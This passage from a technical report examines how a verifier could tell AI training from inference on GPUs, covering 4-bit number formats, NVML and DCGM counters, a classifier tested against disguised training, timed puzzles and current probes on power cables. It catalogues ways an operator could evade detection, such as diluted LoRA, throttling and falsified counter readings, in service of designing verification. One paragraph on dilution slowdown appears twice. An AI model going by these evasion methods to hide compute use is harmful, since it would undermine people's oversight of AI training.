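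An operator that also runs prefill could train without losing speed by using the machines it has declared for prefill, where high intensity is normal. To catch this, the verifier would need evidence that those machines were really processing prompts. It could check the traffic they send to the decode machines. By the earlier estimate for the 80-layer model, eight H100s running prefill should send about 7.5 gigabytes of key-value cache every second. The operator could send meaningless data of the same size, so the verifier would also have to confirm that the decode machines could produce the declared answers from what they received.

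## Numerical precision as a fading sign of training

Training a large language model used to require numbers with at least 16 bits, while inference could often use 8. Precise arithmetic was therefore a possible sign of training. Since 2025, companies have pretrained large models using 4-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic, because it is faster. Some training steps still need more precision, but most of those look much like inference steps.

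### What a number format can hold

A floating-point format is a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several give the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and the rest give its digits. More exponent bits widen the range, and more digit bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring numbers. The last column shows the result of adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 during training.

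| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Next number after 1 | Largest number | Stored result of 1 + 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 | 3.4×10^38 | 1.001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 3.4×10^38 | 1 |
| FP8 (finer version) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 | 1 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 1 |

In the last three formats, rounding erases the update. FP4 can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so a weight of 1 would need an update of more than 0.25 to change. Inference avoids this problem because an operator needs to round the weights only once.

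Gradients pose a different problem because some are millions of times smaller than others. FP16 has no positive number below about 6×10^-8, so it turns most gradients smaller than that into zero. Early 16-bit training programs worked around this by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a large number, then dividing the gradients by the same number before updating the weights. BF16 made this scaling unnecessary because it has almost the same range as FP32.

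### From 32 bits to 4

By the late 2010s, many training programs used mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for matrix products and a 32-bit copy of the weights to preserve small updates. *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2019) reported that training usually used more precise formats and inference less precise ones, including integers. It described 4-bit integers as too coarse to represent a model's weights adequately.

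Nvidia's H100 introduced fast FP8 arithmetic in 2022. Scher and Thiergart cite a company that was using FP8 to train a large language model in 2023, and they conclude that precision is unlikely to distinguish training from inference reliably. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using FP8 for most matrix products. In smaller trial runs, the company found that FP8 changed the loss by less than 0.25%.

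The first long public run in FP4 followed in 2025, when Nvidia trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens using its own 4-bit format, NVFP4 (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*). The model's loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse at coding, with 56.7% against 59.5%.

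Nvidia then used NVFP4 for its own releases. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one trained on 20 trillion tokens, which uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per token for each weight used, training Ultra took about 6.6×10^24 operations, two-thirds of the EU's threshold.

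For comparison, Nvidia switched copies of Ultra to BF16 at three points in the run and trained each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second model in BF16 from the start. The loss gap between the copies and the main run averaged less than 0.4%. This may understate the full effect of 4-bit training, because the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in NVFP4. The main run also became unstable late in training, but switching to BF16 did not fix this, so low precision was probably not the cause.

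In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) made full comparisons at a smaller scale and combined the best parts of earlier methods. After a trillion tokens, the loss exceeded that of BF16 by less than 1.2% for an 8-billion-weight model and less than 0.81% for a 30-billion-weight mixture of experts. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests are weak evidence about which method will work in a long run.

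| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Slightly above 1.5% at the end, compared with FP8 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, standard model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Below 1.2%, compared with BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion | 1 trillion | Below 0.81%, compared with BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 20 trillion | Below 0.4% on average, compared with short BF16 continuations |

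One of Nvidia's experiments gives a rough estimate of how many extra tokens it takes to close these gaps. With an 8-billion-weight model, a rival 4-bit format called MXFP4 ended with a loss about 2.5% above BF16's, while NVFP4's was about 1.5% above. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If closing a gap of one percentage point always took that many more tokens, closing Ultra's 0.4% gap would take about 13% more, though the rate may differ for larger models and longer runs.

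In return, the arithmetic is much faster. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, a November 2026 post, lists the peak speeds of Nvidia's GB300 as 2.5 quadrillion operations per second in BF16, 5 in MXFP8 (an 8-bit format) and 15 in NVFP4. Coarser formats also use less energy per operation.

### What replaces the missing precision

**Block scaling** fits the few available values to the data. NVFP4 divides numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale factor is about 0.02, because 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. The block can then hold 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12, so the chip rounds 0.033 to 0.03. Each scale factor takes 8 bits, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number.

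MXFP4 has blocks of 32 values, and its scale factors must be powers of two. In the same example, the scale factor would be about 0.031, and the gaps between values would be about one and a half times as wide.

**Rotation** deals with outliers. A single very large number forces a large scale factor on its block, and the small numbers in the block then round to zero. To prevent this, the program multiplies the numbers by a fixed grid, R, that spreads each of them over the whole block. In a block of four, for example, 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4. If the program rotates both inputs to the weight gradient, the rotations cancel:

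(RX)ᵀ(R dY) = Xᵀ dY

Rotating the inputs gives the same result, except for smaller rounding errors. Nvidia rotates only the inputs to the weight gradient, while Agrusa and colleagues got better results by also rotating the inputs to the input gradient.

**Random rounding** keeps gradients right on average. A batch contains many tokens, so random rounding errors mostly cancel out, whereas errors that lean one way can compound across layers and training steps, according to Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model needed random rounding of its gradients to converge. Random rounding also helps when an optimizer stores weights in few bits, but it makes results worse in the forward pass because each individual error is larger than with ordinary rounding.

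### What still needs 16 or 32 bits

These techniques have not made 4-bit arithmetic sufficient for the whole model. When Agrusa and colleagues used NVFP4 in every layer of their 8-billion-weight model, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens, even with their improved method. It stayed stable when they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. Nvidia likewise kept the last 16 layers of Ultra in BF16. It also kept several other parts of the model above 4-bit precision, including the attention projections and the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers.

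| Work in 16 or 32 bits | Does inference do it too? |
|---|---|
| The last layers, about 15% of the network | Yes, if the operator serves the model in the formats it trained in |
| Attention scores, normalisation and embeddings | Yes |
| Running sums inside each matrix product | Yes |
| Adding up gradients over small batches and across chips | No |
| Optimizer state and the precise copy of the weights | No |

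The last layers would be the easiest of these to see. If a model does 15% of its matrix operations in BF16 and the rest in NVFP4, the BF16 operations take about half the arithmetic time on a GB300, because BF16 runs at a sixth of the speed of NVFP4. But prefill with the same model in the same formats would show the same split.

The remaining high-precision work that only training needs is tiny by comparison. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model with 10 million tokens per update, Adam does about 0.8 trillion 32-bit operations per update. Normalisation, which inference also needs, would take about 65 trillion for the same tokens, assuming five operations per value and two normalisations in each of 80 layers. A monitor that counted 32-bit operations would therefore hardly detect the optimizer. The update is easier to detect from its memory traffic than from its number format.

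Nikdan and colleagues also used ECO, their method of training without a high-precision copy of the weights, to pretrain a 2.1-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model in FP8 and to fine-tune a 16-billion-weight model with 4-bit integer weights, with almost no loss of quality in either case. They cite an older method that replaces a 32-bit running total with two 16-bit ones. A check for 32-bit weights would miss both methods.

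Training in 4 bits may add one new sign. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, have a built-in instruction for random rounding to FP4 that is of little use in ordinary inference. A chip that reported how often it ran this instruction could help reveal training. But an operator could avoid this sign by running the backward pass in 8 bits with ordinary rounding. At the GB300's peak speeds, the matrix arithmetic would then take about 1.5 times as long.

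### Inference in the same formats

Inference has moved to FP4 as well, because smaller weights speed up decode. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion weights, lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Its developers used quantization-aware training, which imitates the rounding during training so that the model learns to tolerate it. NVIDIA released Ultra in both BF16 and NVFP4. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the BF16 version scored 71.9% and the NVFP4 version scored 69.7%.

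Some developers now deliberately use the same number formats for training and inference. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling 2 Small with NVFP4 in the forward pass of the expert layers and MXFP8 in the backward pass. It kept these settings from the start of pretraining to the last reinforcement learning rollout, so it did not need to adjust the model to a coarser format at the end. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) reports reinforcement learning with low-precision formats in generation and training. The scores of a 30-billion-weight model rose in almost the same way in BF16 as in five low-precision set-ups.

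A verifier that sees 4-bit forward passes therefore learns little about whether a backward pass follows. Inferring training from BF16 is no safer, since a company may serve an older model in BF16 because nobody has converted it to a lower precision.

### Restricting precise arithmetic on inference chips

A government could try to preserve the old difference by requiring inference chips to be slow at precise arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would run inference well but be very inefficient at training, and security hardware that could allow or block particular mathematical operations. Limiting number formats would be one way to implement either idea.

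In 2022, limiting a chip's fast matrix products to 8-bit integers would have made training with the standard methods of the time about 16 times slower. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit matrix products. Without those, a trainer would have had to fall back on the chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic units, which reached only 19.5 trillion. The limit would also have hurt honest users, because much inference still ran in 16 bits.

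Even then, the barrier depended on nobody having yet written the software to overcome it. Agrusa and colleagues cite methods from 2023 and 2024 that made training with 8-bit integers increasingly practical. A ban would have given evaders a reason to develop such methods sooner.

The next table estimates the slowdown on a GB300, using its peak speeds and a model that does 15% of its matrix operations in a more precise format. Times are relative to today's mixture of NVFP4 and BF16, which is set to 1.

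| Fast formats on the chip | How the operator could train | Time for matrix arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, MXFP8 and NVFP4 | 85% NVFP4, 15% BF16 | 1 |
| MXFP8 and NVFP4 | 85% NVFP4, 15% MXFP8 | 0.74 |
| MXFP8 only | All MXFP8 | 1.7 |
| NVFP4 only | 85% NVFP4, 15% emulated BF16 | 1.9 |

A trainer would lose almost nothing by removing BF16, since *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* recommends either BF16 or MXFP8 for the sensitive layers. Removing MXFP8 as well would force the trainer to imitate precise numbers with sums of coarse ones. BF16 has eight significant binary digits and FP4 has two, so replacing one BF16 number takes about four FP4 numbers, and replacing one BF16 product takes about 16 FP4 products. The estimated factor of 1.9 leaves out the work of splitting and recombining the numbers, so the real factor would be higher.

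These differences would be smaller in actual runs than in the table, because chips also spend time on memory and communication. Thinking Machines Lab sped up pretraining by only 8%, and reinforcement learning by 20%, by using NVFP4 in the forward pass instead of MXFP8 throughout. A developer limited to 8-bit arithmetic would therefore lose little speed compared with that recipe.

A chip limited to 4-bit products would also be a poor inference chip for many current models. Kimi K3 uses 8-bit activations, and models that keep their last layers in BF16 would need conversion or emulation. The limit would still hinder training more than inference, because conversion is easier when rounding errors do not feed into later updates. It would not work against every training method, since the small language model that Sarkar and colleagues pretrained with an evolution strategy used only integer arithmetic.

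Any such limit would also take years to reach data centres, and chips already in use would keep all their formats. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inference-only chips would take one to four years, and warn that operators could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training without much effort. Between September 2025 and June 2026, the largest model in Nvidia's published 4-bit pretraining runs grew from 12 billion to 550 billion weights.

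## What counters and test programs on the chip can show

Nvidia's chips can report how busy they are, how much memory is in use and how much power they draw. Software that follows these readings over time can recognise most training, even when it is disguised in many of the ways an operator might try. But an operator that controls the chip's software can falsify the readings, and current chips have no complete protection against this. A verifier that trusts nothing on the chip can send it timed puzzles instead, which show whether the chip is busy but not what it is doing.

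### What Nvidia's tools report

Nvidia supplies several tools for reading a chip's counters, and the more detailed ones slow the chip down more.

The simplest counters come from the NVML library. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of its readings: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction on the link to the host computer. The utilisation readings are cruder than their names suggest. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines processor utilisation as the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. The reading can therefore be 100% during a decode step that leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, just as it can during a training step. Memory utilisation is the share of time in which the chip was reading or writing memory, and it doesn't distinguish reads from writes.

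Each of these utilisation readings covers between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the chip. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on 6,400 H200s, the optimizer update lasts 6.4 milliseconds, so it would take up 0.6% to 4% of the time one reading covers.

DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring program for data centres, gives more detail. It reports how much of the time the chip's tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices), ordinary arithmetic units and memory are active, and measures traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Nvidia describes these readings as averages suited to continuous monitoring at low overhead, which cannot identify the operation that caused a value. The memory reading counts cycles spent "sending or receiving data", according to definitions published by Datadog, so it also combines reads and writes. The A100 and older chips cannot record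 some groups of readings at the same time.

A verifier could combine two DCGM readings into a rough estimate of arithmetic intensity:

(tensor core activity × peak arithmetic speed) ÷ (memory activity × peak bandwidth)

If an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic had its tensor cores active 50% of the time and its memory active 20%, the estimated intensity would be about 740 operations per byte. With the tensor cores at 5% and the memory at 85%, as might happen in decode, it would be about 17. The estimate depends on the number format. If the chip were using 8-bit numbers in the first case, its tensor cores would do twice as many operations per cycle, and the true intensity would be about 1,480.

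Nsight Compute, the slow profiling tool mentioned earlier, measures each kernel separately. A kernel is a program that the chip runs for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The tool can count bytes read and written separately. *Optimas* (2026) describes collecting more than 1,200 counters with the tool's fullest setting. The chip cannot record everything at once, so the tool runs each kernel several times and collects different readings on each pass, as *KEET* (2026) explains. This repetition helps explain the very large slowdown that Rahman and Tajdari report.

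| Signature | The nine NVML readings | DCGM | Nsight Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-pass arithmetic | Mixed with all other activity | Total tensor core activity | Arithmetic in each kernel |
| Stored activations and optimizer state | Total memory in use | Total memory in use | Data moved by each kernel, not what the memory holds |
| Weight writes | Combined with reads | Combined with reads | Bytes written by each kernel |
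| Arithmetic intensity | No | Rough estimate | Yes |
| Number format | No | Partly | Yes |
| Slowdown | Too small to measure | Low | 13 to 54 times the normal running time |

Weight writes are the strongest candidate for a necessary signature of training, but the only tool that can isolate them is too slow for continuous use.

### What detailed counters could add

Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*, used Nsight Compute to check a model's size during inference. A customer who pays for a large model might want this check in case the provider substitutes a smaller one. The method takes readings such as the number of bytes each matrix product loads, then searches for a model that fits the readings but violates the claimed size limit. If such a model exists, the claim may be false.

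The project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests on an H100 and two consumer GPUs, with claimed limits 25% above or below the model's true size. The researchers also tested an operator that splits layers into smaller matrix products to make the model look smaller. Rahman and Tajdari instead summarise the results as distinguishing types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters. Under both descriptions, *Wave* did not try to detect training, so its accuracy cannot be compared with a training detector's.

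The same kind of reading could in principle expose the weight gradient. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the forward product in 16-bit numbers writes 67 MB for 4,096 tokens and 17 MB for 1,024 tokens. The weight gradient writes 134 MB in both cases because its size depends only on the layer. A verifier could look for products whose output stays the same size when the batch changes. An operator could obscure this by splitting the products, as in the *Wave* tests.

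The slowdown would also show the operator when profiling began. At the overhead Rahman and Tajdari report, a 1.6-second training step would take 21 to 86 seconds. The operator could switch to permitted work as soon as its programs slowed down, unless the verifier also controlled when programs could start and stop.

### Recognising training from nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested how much a verifier could learn from NVML alone. They took the nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data centre chip with 192 GB of memory.

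| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, LoRA fine-tuning, language models with up to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training mixed with inference, or made to resemble cryptocurrency mining |
| Inference | 352 | Language models up to DeepSeek-V3, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

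They cut the readings into short windows and calculated 166 numbers for each. Most were simple statistics, such as the average power and how much it varied. Others measured change over time, including how fast memory use grew and how closely each reading matched the one 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, then classified each window as training or not.

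One reading a second is too slow to follow a typical training step, but the readings can still show a regular pattern. If a chip's activity repeats every 1.6 seconds, successive readings fall at different points in the cycle, so they rise and fall about every 2.7 seconds. The classifier can use this false period as long as it is regular. The rise and fall would be weaker if each reading averaged over most of a second.

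With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Shortening the windows to 5 seconds barely changed this, so a verifier would not have to wait long for a result. Logistic regression, a simpler method, was right only 89.8% of the time on the same readings, which suggests that much of the information is in combinations of readings.

The 98.2% figure measures how well the classifier recognises familiar kinds of work. Rahman and Tajdari kept each run's windows entirely in either the training or the test data, but the training data could include other runs of the same program. They introduce the figure as a result for undisguised work, but it is based on 1,396 of the 1,404 runs. Only 983 of the 1,404 were undisguised, so the figure must include at least 413 disguised runs.

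The classifier also worked on new hardware. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. When trained on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data centre chips often fell below 50%. A verifier would therefore need examples from several kinds of chip, but perhaps not from every kind it has to monitor. Many of the same programs ran on several GPUs, so the programs in the test were not necessarily new to the classifier.

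### Disguises the classifier had not seen

A harder test for the classifier is to recognise a disguise it was not trained on. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on them, producing 20 families of disguise. To test each family, they trained a classifier on ordinary work and the other 19 families.

| Family of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained only on undisguised work | Detected with only this family left out |
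|---|---|---|
| Keeping the chip lightly used | 11% | 59.1% |
| Continuously adjusting how busy the chip is | 0% | 80.4% |
| Using as little memory as possible | 18% | 98.2% |
| Imitating scientific computing or mining | 18% to 27% | 99.1% |
| Diluting training with inference | 52% to 60% | 87.3% |
| Adding idle time | 19% to 100% | 97.6% |
| Four families that use several GPUs | 72% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
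| Diluted full training, with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 87.4% |
| Diluted LoRA, with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 42.6% |

The average was 95.2% over the 18 families that did not exploit knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% over all 20. These averages weight each family equally, but an evader who knew the results would choose diluted LoRA, or a lightly used chip if they did not have the classifier. The weakest results are therefore a better guide than the averages to how well the classifier would work against a determined evader.

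Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training so few weights and diluting the work heavily leaves a signal barely above the noise. Because of LoRA's limits, this gap in detection matters much more for a ban on fine-tuning than for a ban on pretraining.

A detection rate of 42.6% could still be useful if the verifier watches for long enough. Over an hour, or 120 separate 30-second windows, the classifier would flag about 51 windows of a disguised run, compared with about 4 of permitted work at the reported false alarm rate of 3.06%. This assumes that the classifier flags every disguised run at about the average rate. But the 42.6% is an average over three versions of the disguise, and a version that fools the classifier in one window may fool it in nearly all of them.

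The slowdown from a disguise is easiest to calculate for dilution and idle time. The most diluted mix of training and inference ran 20 inference batches for every training batch. If the batches are the same size, training gets about 13% of the arithmetic, because a training batch takes three times as much as an inference batch. The run would then take nearly eight times as long as on machines that only trained. The version with the most idle time left the chip unused for 95% of the run, which makes the run 20 times as long.

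If the batches are the same size, a training batch takes three times as much arithmetic as an inference batch, so training gets about 13% of the total. The run would then take nearly eight times as long as on machines that only did training. The version with the most idle time left the chip unused for 95% of the run, which makes the run 20 times as long.

Knowing how the classifier worked helped evaders greatly at first. One of their programs exploited the length of the classifier's time windows, and another used a copy of the classifier to decide when to pause training. Such attacks escaped the fourth-round classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on these attacks, the classifier detected all of them, but a verifier can only retrain on attacks it knows about. So a verifier has good reason to keep its classifier secret and replace it often. Rahman and Tajdari leave for future work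 whether evaders with inside knowledge can always avoid detection, and how much performance they would lose.

The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging, because any large training run uses many. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results partly to distinctive NVLink traffic during training. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have detected it indirectly, perhaps through its effect on power.

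### What the study left out

All the experiments ran on single machines with at most eight GPUs. Large training runs use thousands of machines and may be easier to recognise because the chips have to exchange gradients at every step. Rahman and Tajdari expect this but have not tested it.

The choice of permitted work matters more for a data centre that is allowed to run only inference. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many users at once, the main work of such a site, as a gap in their tests, so the false alarm rate is unknown for a busy server or a machine that does only prefill. Prefill is probably harder to distinguish from training, because the two have matching arithmetic intensity.

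The disguises all used PyTorch, a standard software library for building and training models. An evader that wrote its own kernels could control the chip's activity more finely. None of the 20 families includes training that uses only forward passes. The study also covers only Nvidia chips, so Google's and Huawei's chips would need their own readings and examples.

### Making the readings trustworthy

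All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but an operator that owns the machines could falsify them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can directly control and reset today's performance counters. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a chip would need before a verifier could rely on its readings.

**A protected reading path** would carry each value from the circuit that measures it to the monitoring program without relying on software that the operator can change. O'Gara and colleagues describe "secure meters" that would count arithmetic operations, memory transfers and tensor core use, and that users could not reset. The totals would have to survive a power cut, or an operator could erase them by switching the chip off. Flash memory would preserve them, but the chip cannot rewrite it constantly. One solution is to save the totals about once an hour and add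 a capacitor with enough charge to save them again if the power fails.

**A signed channel** would stop the operator from changing the readings on their way to the verifier. Each chip would sign its readings with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the verifier would check the signature with the matching public key. The verifier would also send a new random number each time for the chip to include in the signed message, so that the operator couldn't replay old readings.

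**Secure boot** would protect the monitoring program from tampering. When the chip starts, code built permanently into it checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on. Without secure boot, an operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Parts of this system already exist. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the confidential computing mode of Nvidia's H100, which is meant to keep a customer's data private from whoever runs the machine. Each chip derives a signing key from its own identity and records which built-in software it has loaded. A remote customer can check a signed report of that record. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services on related technology, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it.

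Chips still lack a trustworthy way to report their counter readings. A signed report of what software the chip loaded does not show whether later counter readings are true. Monfared and colleagues note that the H100 has no sealed log of its activity. O'Gara and colleagues write that engineers still have to develop secure meters, and in June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari still described building suitable hardware as an open problem.

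The existing parts are also weaker than a treaty would require. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in ordinary processors, and Monfared and colleagues cite low-cost attacks on Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia says this mode isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks, but an operator that owns the chips can take them apart. If it extracted a chip's private key, it could sign false readings in that chip's name. Gloria Z sees the difficulty of auditing the hardware itself as the biggest problem. A signature proves which chip produced a reading, but a rival state would still need to know that the chip has no hidden way of producing false readings.

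A meter outside the chip can catch some false readings without new chip hardware. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to an inexpensive smart plug and compared its readings with the chip's own. For undisguised work, the power at the wall was about

0.97 × the power reported by the chip + 76 watts

with a typical error of 38 watts. If an operator understated the chip's power by 200 watts, the plug would probably reveal it. The plug also exposed activity that the chip's readings missed. Several disguises kept the computer's ordinary processor busy, which raised the power used outside the GPU from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. But a power meter can check only one of the nine readings. An operator could report the true power and falsify the other eight.

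### Timed tests on an untrusted chip

Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the chip's own readings. In their method, the verifier sends the chip a task that takes a predictable time, then checks the answer and how long it took. A late answer suggests that the chip was doing something else.

| Test | What the chip has to do | What a late answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try random inputs until one gives a result below a target | Other work is using the processor or memory |
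| Repeated squaring | Square a large number many times in a row | Other work is using the ordinary arithmetic units |
| Matrix search | Multiply large random matrices until a result meets a target | Other work is using the tensor cores |
| Memory residency | Process data that should already be in the chip's memory | Some of the data is elsewhere |

Each task includes a new random number, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. The matrix test used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of them takes about 7×10^13 operations, or 71 milliseconds on an H100 at its full rated speed. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the multiplication, by multiplying the matrices by a random vector and comparing the results. Doing this five times takes about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication, and a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance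 of passing all five checks.

The search tests depend on luck, so a single late answer is weak evidence of hidden work. The time to find a solution follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. After n solutions, the uncertainty in the measured average is therefore about 1/√n of its value. To detect hidden work that slows the chip by 10%, with a margin of two standard errors, the verifier would need about 400 solutions. Repeated squaring needs fewer samples because each step depends on the result of the last, which makes its running time much steadier.

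Monfared and colleagues ran the tests alongside language models of different sizes, and the larger models generally delayed the tests' answers more. All the models were running inference, so the experiments did not show that any test can detect training. There is little reason to expect a test to distinguish training from prefill, because both keep the tensor cores busy. The researchers also set no alarm threshold and reported no error rates.

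These tests could be more useful on chips that the operator has declared idle, because a late answer there would be suspicious whatever its cause. They might also help during decode, which leaves most of the arithmetic units unused. A verifier could fill that spare capacity with matrix multiplications, leaving less for training. This would also burden honest operators, since the tests that ran continuously raised power use and noticeably slowed the language models.

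The memory test takes much less computing time because it runs only at random moments, up to two minutes apart in the experiments. The verifier first loads 60 GB of random data into the chip's memory. At each check, the chip must combine the data with a new random number and return the result. When Monfared and colleagues kept the data in the host computer's memory instead, the result took more than 350 milliseconds longer. Running a 72-billion-weight model that needed the same space on the chip caused a similar delay.

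Smaller violations would be harder to detect. Moving 1.1 GB of data would free enough space for one chip's share of the training state of a 70-billion-weight model spread over 1,024 chips. If the delay grows in proportion to the amount of data moved, this would add only about 6 milliseconds. The operator may not need to move anything, because 60 GB of test data leaves 20 GB free on an 80 GB chip.

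Filling the rest of the memory would close that gap but leave no room for permitted work. Even the 60 GB could otherwise hold the key-value cache for about 183,000 tokens in the earlier 80-layer example. Monfared and colleagues measured almost no loss of speed, but a server with many users or long conversations would have to turn some users away.

An operator could also have a different chip answer the puzzles. Monfared and colleagues propose a test that identifies which GPU model did the work from tiny rounding differences, which vary between models. The test cannot distinguish two chips of the same model, so an operator could use a spare H100 to answer in place of one that was training. To rule this out, the verifier would need either a trustworthy key in each chip or a reliable count of every chip on the site.

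## What the current drawn by a single GPU shows

A few seconds of current, measured by a sensor around a GPU's power cable, are enough to recognise most training, even when the operator tries to disguise it. Two studies from late 2026 tested this, each on a single Nvidia H200. Gargiulo and Kulp taught a classifier to recognise training. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by the work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different.

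### A coil around the cable

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that closes around a cable without cutting it. When the current in the cable changes, so does the magnetic field around it, which produces a small voltage in the coil. The recorder calculates from this voltage how the current rose and fell. A steady current produces no voltage. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responded only to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second, so it could not measure the GPU's average power.

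Kimpson and colleagues point out that the reading reaches the verifier without passing through any chip or program the operator controls, so the operator's software cannot falsify it.

The probe also detects brief events that the GPU's own power readings can miss. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) found in *Part-time Power Measurements* that the built-in sensors of the A100 and H100 sample power only 25% of the time, and that the standard reading is an average over one second. If a chip's power fell by two-thirds for 50 milliseconds, a full one-second average would fall by only about 3%, which is less than the error of about 5% that they reported for the readings.

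But Kimpson's probe did not measure the current that a plug-in GPU card draws through the slot connecting it to the computer. A card can draw up to 75 watts this way, which is an eighth of the total for a 600-watt card.

### Why a weight update appears as a dip

During the optimizer update, most of the arithmetic units sit idle while the chip moves data, but the forward and backward passes before and after it keep them busy. The update takes at least 47 milliseconds on a single H200 for an 8-billion-weight model trained with standard Adam.

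A GPU draws less power while it waits for data from memory. *FinGraV* (Singhania, Aga and Ibrahim, 2024) found that, on AMD's MI300X, matrix operations limited by arithmetic drew considerably more power than those limited by memory. The difference may be smaller in a real training update, because the tests ran each operation repeatedly, which kept most of its data in the chip's caches. An update has to use main memory, which takes extra power.

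Gargiulo and Kulp found that the current's rapid fluctuations were weaker during the update than in the phases around it, and that more of the signal was at low frequencies. Their probe could not measure the average current, so they could not tell whether the average also fell.

### Seventeen models and four disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp used 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. For each model, they made ten five-second recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA and training with gradient accumulation. They also recorded 25 other programs, such as sorting and plain matrix multiplication, bringing the total to 930 recordings.

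The classifier first separated AI from other work, then training from inference. It used 30 measurements of each recording, such as how much of the signal fell in each frequency band and how often the chip switched between active and quiet. None of these depended on the signal's overall strength. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right about 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

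Accuracy was still 95% when the researchers reduced the rate from nearly 10 million readings a second to 38,000, so a verifier could use a slower recorder. It would be cheaper, and operators might object to it less because it would probably reveal less about their models. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which observers recovered a model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions.

All the inference in this study was prefill, in batches the same size as the training batches. This made the test harder in one way, because prefill is the kind of inference most like training. But real servers also decode, and the study reports no false alarm rate for decode or for a mixture of prefill and decode.

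The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. To test each disguise, they trained the classifier on ordinary work and the other three disguises. The table also gives the loss of throughput, which they reported for four of the models.

| Disguise | Training detected | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | At least 99% | 28% to 56% |
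| Throttling | At least 99% | 39% to 42% |
| Dilution with inference | At least 99% | 48% to 56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 34% to 69% |

The extra rule looks for the update by measuring the depth of the deepest dip in the recording:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

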